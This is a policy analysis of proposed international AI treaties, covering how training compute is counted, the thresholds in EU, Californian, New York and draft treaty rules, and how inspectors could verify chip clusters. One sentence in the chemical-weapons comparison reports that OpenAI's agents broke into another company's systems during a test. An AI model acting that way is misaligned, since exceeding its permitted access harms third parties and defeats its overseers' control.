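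The claim is plausible because a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. To enforce controls on inference, inspectors would have to watch many smaller sites, most of them doing ordinary commercial work, and know which model each was running and perhaps for what. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest such controls may already be relevant. If AI accounts for a large part of the acceleration there, a treaty that restricts only training would leave that contribution in place. However, speeding up human researchers is still far from replacing them, and Scher and colleagues do not specify how much automation would make controls on inference necessary. SB 27 would already control inference by limiting the running of AI agents for frontier research.

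### Regulating use instead

People who prefer to regulate the use of AI generally accept that it can be dangerous, but want the law to act where harm occurs. *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of a model that is asked to write a persuasive email and may have no way to tell whether it is for marketing or phishing. The paper argues that defences should therefore lie mainly outside models, at the places where attackers use the output, such as email systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports the opposing argument that some outputs are harmful in themselves, and that developers can prevent those most efficiently while they are making the model.

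Kapoor and Narayanan also object on grounds of liberty and democratic control. They think a restriction needs more justification if it is based on predicted harm, if it burdens the makers of a tool for what criminals do with it, or if a government imposes it by emergency decree. A treaty restricting development would be based on predicted harm and would burden toolmakers, but it would not be an emergency decree if legislatures ratified it in the usual way.

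The best-known official statement of the position is Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to basic tasks merely because a large model performed them. He also warned that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so.

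Newsom's point about smaller models is an objection to measuring models by size, and a rule on development could use a different measure. His point about settings supports regulating use, but how strongly depends on how heavy SB 1047's duties were. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. A company would have had to do that once for its model, whatever tasks customers then used the model for.

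Newsom was also judging a state law. By his count, California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and it can regulate anyone who uses AI within its borders, so it could choose whether to regulate development or use. Treaty parties cannot police use on a rival's territory. Newsom also accepted some need for precaution. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he left open a California-only approach if Congress did nothing.

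### What development duties would cost

Limiting development would delay or prevent the benefits that better models could bring to medicine, science and ordinary work. A requirement to report large training runs would delay them very little, but the halt that Scher and colleagues propose might last for decades. Their proposal would leave current models in use and exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but they accept that people would still go without some benefits. They also expect the halt to hurt industry and financial markets and end the American lead, and they see a risk that inspections would leak secrets.

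Restrictions on research have a poor record in encryption, a related field. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government tried to limit encryption software through export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls on AI to escalate similarly, from licences for models to limits on open publication and perhaps on researchers' travel. A treaty could limit those powers, but governments would be under pressure to move the limit as training became cheaper.

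Development rules could also concentrate power. Large companies can afford permits and inspections more easily than their challengers can, and a state that keeps registers of chips and researchers could misuse them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger to political freedom but reply that on the present course one to ten people might end up in control of superintelligence, which would be far worse. That reply is persuasive only to someone who thinks that superintelligence is feasible and that a few people could control it. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI would see new government powers with very little benefit to justify them.

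Governments can regulate both extreme risks and present harms, as the EU did in its AI Act, but negotiators and legislators who spend years on a treaty will have less time for everything else. A treaty on frontier training would do nothing for a person whom a faulty program turns down for a job or wrongly identifies as a suspect. A review of *AI as Normal Technology* at Jotwell, a site where scholars recommend recent work, notes that the paper's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and job losses. Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of extreme risks can therefore still support those laws.

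### What happened with chemical and biological weapons

Governments faced a similar choice with chemical and biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods" in war, but left states free to develop, make and store both. Many signatories also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which turned the treaty into a promise not to strike first. The great powers kept large stocks. In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe did not use gas against one another on the battlefield, largely because each feared retaliation. States were less restrained against enemies who could not retaliate. Italy and Iraq were both parties to the Protocol, but Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s.

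Later treaties also restricted what states do before they use a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, though its main prohibition does not mention research. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans development, production and possession as well as use. It also created an inspectorate in The Hague, which confirmed in 2023 that the last declared stocks had been destroyed. The Trump-Xi statement on military AI resembles the Protocol, while a treaty on frontier AI development would be closer to the two conventions.

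The conventions also show the importance of inspection. The 1972 treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. The chemical convention has one of the strongest inspection systems of any arms treaty, yet its investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

The comparison is weakest where it relies on purpose. Both conventions permit work with dangerous substances for peaceful purposes and forbid the same work for weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention also lists specific chemicals. A developer training a general-purpose model takes the same steps whether its customers will write advertisements or plan attacks, so an inspector learns little by asking about the purpose.

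States also had less to give up with chemical weapons than with frontier models. By the 1990s many generals considered gas of limited military value, and nerve agents had no consumer market. Frontier models earn money, and governments hope they will bring economic growth and military advantage. Destroying them would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can watch a tonne of nerve agent burn but cannot be sure that a company has deleted every copy of a model.

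In one respect, governments have more reason to regulate the development of AI than that of poison gas, because AI can cause harm while it is still being tested. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, whereas a sealed gas shell in a depot rarely hurts anyone until an army fires it.

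## Training compute: what is counted and how

Most laws and draft treaties identify frontier systems by training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the first full case for this measure. Their main argument is based on scaling laws, which describe how language models' errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve as training compute increases. Models that make fewer errors are usually more capable, and more capable models generally carry more risk, partly because people rely on them more.

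Supporters of compute thresholds also give practical reasons for them. A company that rents out chips can check how much compute a developer used without seeing the model's code or data. Developers can't easily evade the threshold, because training with less compute normally produces a weaker model. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms and universities.

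Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute only as a first filter. A developer above the threshold would notify the government and test its model, and the results would help determine which precautions it had to take. They accepted some precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators could lift them later. A treaty that prohibits training above a compute threshold goes further than they recommended. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork and tests, but a prohibition prevents anyone from training the model and finding out that it is harmless.

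### Two ways to count

One method starts from the design of the model. The six operations that training takes per parameter for each token consist of about two to predict the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act and below the 10^26 threshold in American state laws. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about 3.6 × 10^25. Anthropic's chief executive said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

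The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The run in the example would take about 66 days on 16,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give both formulas and explain how the Commission will apply the AI Act. Developers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30%, and the Commission expects a first estimate before the large pre-training run begins. A developer could therefore honestly report a run of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP as 0.97 × 10^25, just below the 10^25 threshold. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method unimportant because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, a rate at which it grows 30% in about ten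 weeks. Their argument is reasonable for a threshold that developers will soon pass anyway, but weaker for a treaty limit, because developers would have a strong incentive to train right up to it.

The first formula can give a very inaccurate result for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the base for the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 4 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues report for R1. Counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. The Commission offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, and a treaty would need to limit its use similarly.

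The hardware formula would be more useful to inspectors. They might learn the number of chips and the dates of the run from site visits and power use, although only the developer would know the utilisation. Even without that figure, they could calculate an upper limit, since utilisation cannot exceed 100%. In 66 days, 16,000 H100s can perform at most 9 × 10^25 operations at 16-bit precision, so inspectors could rule out a run of 10^26 operations at that site.

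### What goes into the total

That upper limit depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same chips could have performed 1.8 × 10^26 operations in the same 66 days. A treaty therefore has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. If operations were weighted by their number of bits, with a 16-bit operation counting as one, the example run would come to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 8 bits and 0.9 × 10^25 at 4 bits. The developer could then get below the EU's threshold by training at 4 bits, even if the resulting model were nearly the same.

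The Commission prevents this by counting every operation equally. MIRI's draft treaty uses either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The two rules give the same total for formats of 16 bits or fewer. MIRI's rule would presumably double the count for 32-bit training, but developers now do little large-scale training at that precision. The EU's AI Act counts floating-point operations, while the American definitions quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* count "integer or floating-point operations". If developers learned to train large models with whole numbers, only the American wording would clearly cover such training.

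Another question is whether to count failed runs and experiments. Leading companies spend a lot of compute finding out which training recipes work best, according to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The Commission leaves out experiments that improve the final model only through what people learn from them. It also leaves out safety testing. MIRI's draft defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, including large searches for the best training settings if they update parameters along the way.

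Suppose a developer makes 1,000 trial runs of 10^22 FLOP each to choose settings for its final model. The Commission would not count these runs toward the final model's total, but under MIRI's definition they could together be a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's rule suits a threshold meant to indicate how capable one model is, because a discarded run leaves nothing in the model's parameters. MIRI also wants to slow research, so it has a reason to count the trial runs. MIRI's rule is also easier to check. If inspectors find that a site did three times as much computing as the developer declared, the developer could answer under the Commission's rule that the rest went on failed experiments. The inspectors would then need the developer's internal records to check this.

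### Training after pre-training

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count pre-training alone. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute, or up to 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so counting fine-tuning would require repeated measurement. Yet they cited estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

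Their second argument is weaker now because post-training takes a much larger share of training compute. A model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training stays below the American threshold if post-training adds 1%, but exceeds it, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, if post-training takes as much compute as pre-training. If a treaty counted only pre-training, developers could also avoid its limit by moving work to post-training.

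All three sets of rules count post-training compute. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. MIRI's definition covers the same activities and treats any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and keeps improving it could therefore exceed the EU's threshold months after release, and the Commission expects developers to track cumulative compute.

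Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count. The model attempts many problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, most of which the developer may discard. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. If the model being trained also generates the samples, generating them takes about 200 operations per parameter for each token of sample length, and training on the 10 takes about 60. A rule that counted only the compute used to update the parameters would include 60 of those 260 operations. SB 53 does not specify how to count discarded attempts.

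### Models made from other models

A developer can combine two trained models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no compute. Two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP are each below the EU's threshold, but the Commission adds their totals, so the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission also includes the original model's compute when a developer starts training from an existing model's parameters. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists reusing parts of existing models and expanding a smaller model among the known ways to stay under a threshold, and the Commission's rule covers both. MIRI's definition is less clear on merging, because averaging involves no search or learning, so a developer could argue that it isn't a training run.

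Developers can also train a model on text generated by another model. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generates a trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a 30-billion-parameter model.

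- Writing the data takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Training the small model takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^12, or 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Under the Commission's rule the total is 9.8 × 10^23, about a tenth of the EU's threshold.
- If the large model's own training counted too, the total would be about 3.7 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

The Commission's rule misses a small model that has gained dangerous capabilities from a large one. The alternative would cover every model trained on a large model's output, including many that are weak or narrow, and a developer that bought this data might not know how much compute its supplier had used. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, took a middle course by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

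The Commission treats a third party that modifies a model as the provider of a new model, and so responsible for it, if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model, that means 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5 trillion further tokens. If the modifier cannot determine or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledged that few modifications would use that much compute in 2025.

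This rule allows gradual growth. If three firms modified a model in turn, each adding 30% to its compute, none would cross the one-third threshold, even though the total would have more than doubled. The Commission calls the fraction indicative, so it could still intervene, but a treaty inspector facing a reluctant government might not have that discretion. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, where the developer keeps control of the parameters, the Commission decides case by case which of them made the modification.

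SB 53 takes a simpler approach. It applies to anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to do so. A company that adapts a model someone else trained at that scale is not covered unless its own work also exceeds 10^26 operations.

### Thresholds in law

| Law | Training compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text (Commission guideline) | Duties apply since August 2025 |
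| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act until 2 August 2026. Both state laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has opened registration for these developers. The proposed treaties include limits much lower than any of the frontier-model figures.

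The EU combines its lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, with a test of what the model produces. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds the threshold but generates no language, so the Commission does not expect it to be a general-purpose model. A model that only transcribes speech meets both conditions, but the Commission would still exclude it. A treaty could use similar tests to avoid covering large scientific models, but before training, a developer can only predict what its model will be able to do, and might describe a general model as narrow.

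Biology models need a lower threshold. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences could help someone design a pathogen even though it is far smaller than a frontier language model, and the Executive Order set its threshold for such models a thousand times lower than its general one. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and found none, so a treaty with a single threshold at that level would have missed them all. The EU's 10^23 guideline would not cover most of these models either, because they do not generate language.

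According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the order also required reports on computing clusters with fast internal connections and a capacity above 10^20 operations a second. That is the capacity of about 100,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10^26-operation run in about a month. A rule on clusters lets a government identify who could train a large model, even if nobody has declared a plan to do so.

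Governments have argued for some time about whether the EU's 10^25 threshold is too low. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that the Commission can change the threshold without a new law and had listed a review among its 2026 priorities. The Commission had not committed to a change by April, and the threshold was still 10^25 in September.

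### How many models are above the lines

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently place below that threshold. It put only two above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the Claude figure was speculative. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists at least 324 models at or above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

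The numbers for late 2026 are certainly higher, but nobody outside the companies can give an exact count. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that observers expected tens more models to pass 10^25 within months. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, according to its 2026 research summary. In 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold of 10^26 that covered one or two models in 2025 could therefore cover dozens when New York's law takes effect.

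These counts also depend on what is considered a single model. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The number would be much higher if a law counted every released version separately. Epoch also counts only publicly known models, whereas a treaty on development would have to cover models that companies use internally.

Many of the estimates are rough. Epoch AI considers its most reliable figures accurate to within a factor of 3 and its speculative ones to within a factor of 30. When a developer publishes too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI often infers it from the model's scores on standard tests. In a check against models whose compute it knew, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below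 it.

Regulators get their compute figures from developers. A company that notifies the Commission must report its compute to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at the number, but Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of checking such figures or finding undeclared training runs. The EU's capacity to investigate is also small, with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

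Cloud companies keep billing records of how many chips each customer uses and for how long, which would supply much of the data needed for the hardware formula. Those records do not cover developers that own their data centres, or customers that spread a run across several providers. Ansari describes software that can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer that is trying to hide its training.

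H100s contain counters that record operations, but these are meant for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's firmware might be able to interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If that is right, a treaty that came into force in 2027 would have to rely on inspections, records and intelligence until at least 2032.

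## Thresholds in draft treaties: the numbers and the reasons for them

Under current law, a developer that trains a model above a compute threshold mostly has to report and test it. Several draft treaties would forbid such training instead, and the highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that the proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing legislation. An exception is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a plan for institutions modelled on nuclear agreements. It uses 10^26 FLOP, the figure in American state laws, as the usual trigger for extra scrutiny.

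Five other drafts give numbers for a treaty that would limit training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) was one of the first. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) is a plan to keep AI from causing human extinction for at least 20 years. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay from the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments should not let anyone build superintelligence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes controls on chips that would let governments pause large training runs. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is the most detailed.

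| Draft | Duties short of a ban | Ban on training | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Regulation above 10^21 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | "Higher scrutiny" above 10^25 FLOP | Possibly above 10^25 FLOP | "Higher scrutiny" above 10^20 FLOP/s |
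| *A Narrow Path* | Licence above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | Registration above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | Extra checks on clusters from 10^18 FLOP/s; ban on running a model above 10^20 |

About 100 H100s have a combined speed of 10^17 FLOP/s, and about 100,000 have a speed of 10^20.

The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments could verify agreements like these. The comparison also lists 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for a ban in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but the proposal itself presents 10^25 as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and it focuses more on how to enforce a limit than on where to set it. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the group may well have intended a ban at that level. The comparison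 places Aguirre's 10^25 threshold under licensing, although Aguirre asks developers at that level only to register their runs and report the compute, and bases licensing on what a system can do.

### A halt or a ceiling

MIRI's ban is meant as a halt, and Scher and colleagues deliberately set its threshold slightly below the compute used to train some strong models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars, so the ban would apply to many companies that nobody considers leading AI developers.

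The halt would leave existing models in use. By MIRI's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with published parameters. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is meant to stop large improvements to these older models while allowing ordinary fine-tuning.

Miotti's 2023 draft sets the same limit of 10^24 FLOP but is stricter, because it would also require states to prohibit the possession and use of any model above it. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so under the draft as written it would have had to withdraw and delete the model.

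Aguirre's ban sets a compute ceiling of 10^27 FLOP to prevent a runaway development of superintelligence. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay, he says he chose this number because it was more than anyone had yet used to train a system. He accepts that a compute limit is a blunt tool and that, unless it is quite low, it probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society.

He therefore relies on other rules below the ceiling. The essay's *Appendixes* set out a regime for systems that are highly capable, general and able to act on their own. Their developers would need a national authority to approve a safety plan before training. They would also be liable for any harm the system did, even without negligence, unless they could show that it was safe or otherwise qualified for an exemption. One exemption is for models at or below a tenth of the compute ceiling.

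The two proposals differ mainly over whether governments can supervise the training of very capable models. Aguirre thinks that licences, audits and liability could manage most of the risk, with the ceiling as a last defence. Scher and colleagues reply to plans of this kind that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to give an advanced AI human values. If they are right, a licence for a run of 10^26 FLOP would mean little, because the officials who issued it could not tell whether the resulting model would be safe. But their ban gives up a great deal of useful AI, and if they are wrong, governments could have achieved the same safety while giving up less.

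A ceiling can also become a halt if nobody raises it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about half the training compute that Aguirre's limit allows. If the largest runs keep growing at their past rate, developers will soon pass 10^27 FLOP, and one may already have done so with an undisclosed model. A limit set above every existing system in March 2025 could forbid the next generation of models by the time a treaty entered into force.

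### Why MIRI chose a low number

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the fullest explanation of any of these thresholds. MIRI wants people to have the best AI they can without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk, but says nobody knows at what point the risk would rise substantially.

Scaling laws don't help much here, because researchers would still have to connect accuracy in predicting text to an ability that matters, such as running an AI research project without human help. The laws also assume that training methods and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly. MIRI calls its limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where a sensible driver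 would brake hard.

MIRI also thought that the best models of 2025 might already be close to dangerous. AI companies had started to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and anecdotes suggested that AI was speeding up work inside the companies. METR's findings at Anthropic a year later support the concern about faster work much better than the anecdotes did.

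The limit also has to allow for delay, since MIRI imagines that a treaty will take one or two years to come into effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve as much as a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods. DeepSeek-R1 used four times the limit, so at that rate a developer could match it within the limit after about 15 months. MIRI suspects that the true rate is faster.

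These reasons support a low threshold better than they support 10^24 FLOP in particular. The same uncertainty could justify 10^23 or 10^25, and MIRI says it isn't attached to its figure. But a limit below the frontier has one solid advantage over a limit above it, because governments have some experience of what that much compute produces. Developers have released dozens of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and none has caused a catastrophe, whereas governments have no such experience of a run just below 10^27.

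*Taking control* (2023), a companion paper to Miotti's draft, argues that the same threshold would restrict little AI development, because the vast majority needs far less than 10^24 FLOP. That is probably still true of the vast majority of projects, though not of the ones most people use. Anyone who wanted a new general-purpose chatbot better than 2025's would have to wait for the ban to end or for better methods, and MIRI's draft also restricts research into such methods. The treaty's officials could let exempt projects, such as medical systems, exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

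### The monitored band

Scher and colleagues would allow training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under close supervision. The developer's government would have to report the run in advance and provide all the training code, supervised access to the data, and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors on site would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Officials could ask for saved copies of the model during training and pause the run if they saw worrying behaviour.

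MIRI put the bottom of the band at 10^22 FLOP because hobbyists would not reach it by accident and models of that size had so far looked harmless. Supervised runs would also show officials whether models trained within the limits kept getting better. If they did, officials would know that someone was improving the methods despite the restrictions on research, and they could lower the thresholds.

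The procedure seems heavy for projects of this size, because two governments would have to send inspectors to every new one. If a run of 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars, one of 10^22 costs about 10,000 dollars, which a single research grant could cover. Epoch AI had found hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP by 2025, and there must be many more above 10^22.

Another version of the draft, *Article IV* on the If Anyone Builds It website, has the same numbers but a lighter procedure. A developer could go ahead if the international agency did not answer within 30 days, although the agency could extend the period by giving notice. The other version would instead block a 10,000-dollar experiment if Washington or Beijing did not answer. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, keeps the same numbers.

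### Why most drafts also limit speed

Most of the drafts pair a limit on the total compute used in a training run with a limit on computing speed, because an inspector outside a building cannot see how many operations a run has used, and chips are easier to count. In practice, the speed limit restricts how many chips anyone may connect without supervision. A small enough unsupervised cluster would take impractically long to reach the forbidden total.

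Suppose a laboratory owns 16 H100s, the most that MIRI would allow outside monitored facilities, and trains on them with 16-bit numbers at 40% of the chips' rated speed.

- The cluster performs 16 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s.
- It needs 10^22 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15), or 1.6 million seconds, to reach the monitored threshold. That is about 18 days.
- It needs a hundred times as long, about five years, to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP.

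Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, and calculate that a run would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the banned level. Under either set of assumptions, the laboratory could secretly do a run that it should have reported, but a banned run would be very slow. MIRI thinks a two-year run would be unprecedented and that someone might notice it.

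The cluster limit does less to protect the ban on large post-training runs. The 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months on the first set of assumptions and in 73 days on MIRI's. A small company could therefore make a forbidden improvement to an existing model on hardware it never had to declare. To prevent that, drafters would have to lower the cluster limit or accept a higher post-training limit. Scher and colleagues mention a possible cluster limit of eight H100-equivalents, which would double both times.

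The limit of 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, but MIRI notes that a well-funded university laboratory might have a cluster of about that size. To make it harder to split a large cluster into small ones, the draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work together over a network. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would therefore need supervision if they were in one building. The draft also limits the chips' combined memory.

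Dividing a draft's limit on total compute by its limit on speed gives the time a cluster at the speed limit, running at full speed, would take to reach the total. In *A Narrow Path*, a cluster at the licensing limit of 10^17 FLOP/s would take three years at full speed, or eight at 40%, to reach the licensing total of 10^25 FLOP. The ratio is the same for its two bans. A developer who kept to the speed limit would therefore be unlikely to cross the total. Aguirre's limits are less closely matched, since a cluster of 10^18 FLOP/s running at 40% would reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten months. That matters less because the developer would only have to register at that point, and the same cluster would take 80 years to reach his ban.

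*Keep the Future Human* also uses a speed limit to restrict how models are run. It would ban running a model above 10^20 FLOP/s, because a system that can think very fast, or in very many copies, might be dangerous regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the limit at about 500 million tokens a second. A single conversation runs far below that rate, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might reach it. The *Appendixes* approximate the rate as the speed of the whole cluster running the model, so a company could exceed the limit just by gaining customers. A treaty would need to specify whether separate conversations count as one system.

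### What inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, divide verification into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. In their view, the first two remain feasible as thresholds fall, because officials already know about the chips or can follow them from a few factories, but finding undeclared chips gets much harder.

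They conclude that governments could still find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which looks out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. An installation of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

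The number of places to check also grows. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. An agency of similar size could perhaps monitor the large data centres, but monitoring the small ones would require an agency many times bigger.

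The next table sets these findings beside the thresholds. The times again assume H100s working with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation.

| Chips at the site | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very high | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | High | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Much lower | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
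| 100 | Very low | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

A site with 1,000 chips, a tenth of the size that governments could expect to find, would take about a month to exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's ban. A site with 10,000 chips would take only three days, so inspectors might not spot the building on satellite images until long after the run had finished. Governments that want a threshold this low have to know where the chips are beforehand, because they cannot enforce it by looking for suspicious sites and interrupting them.

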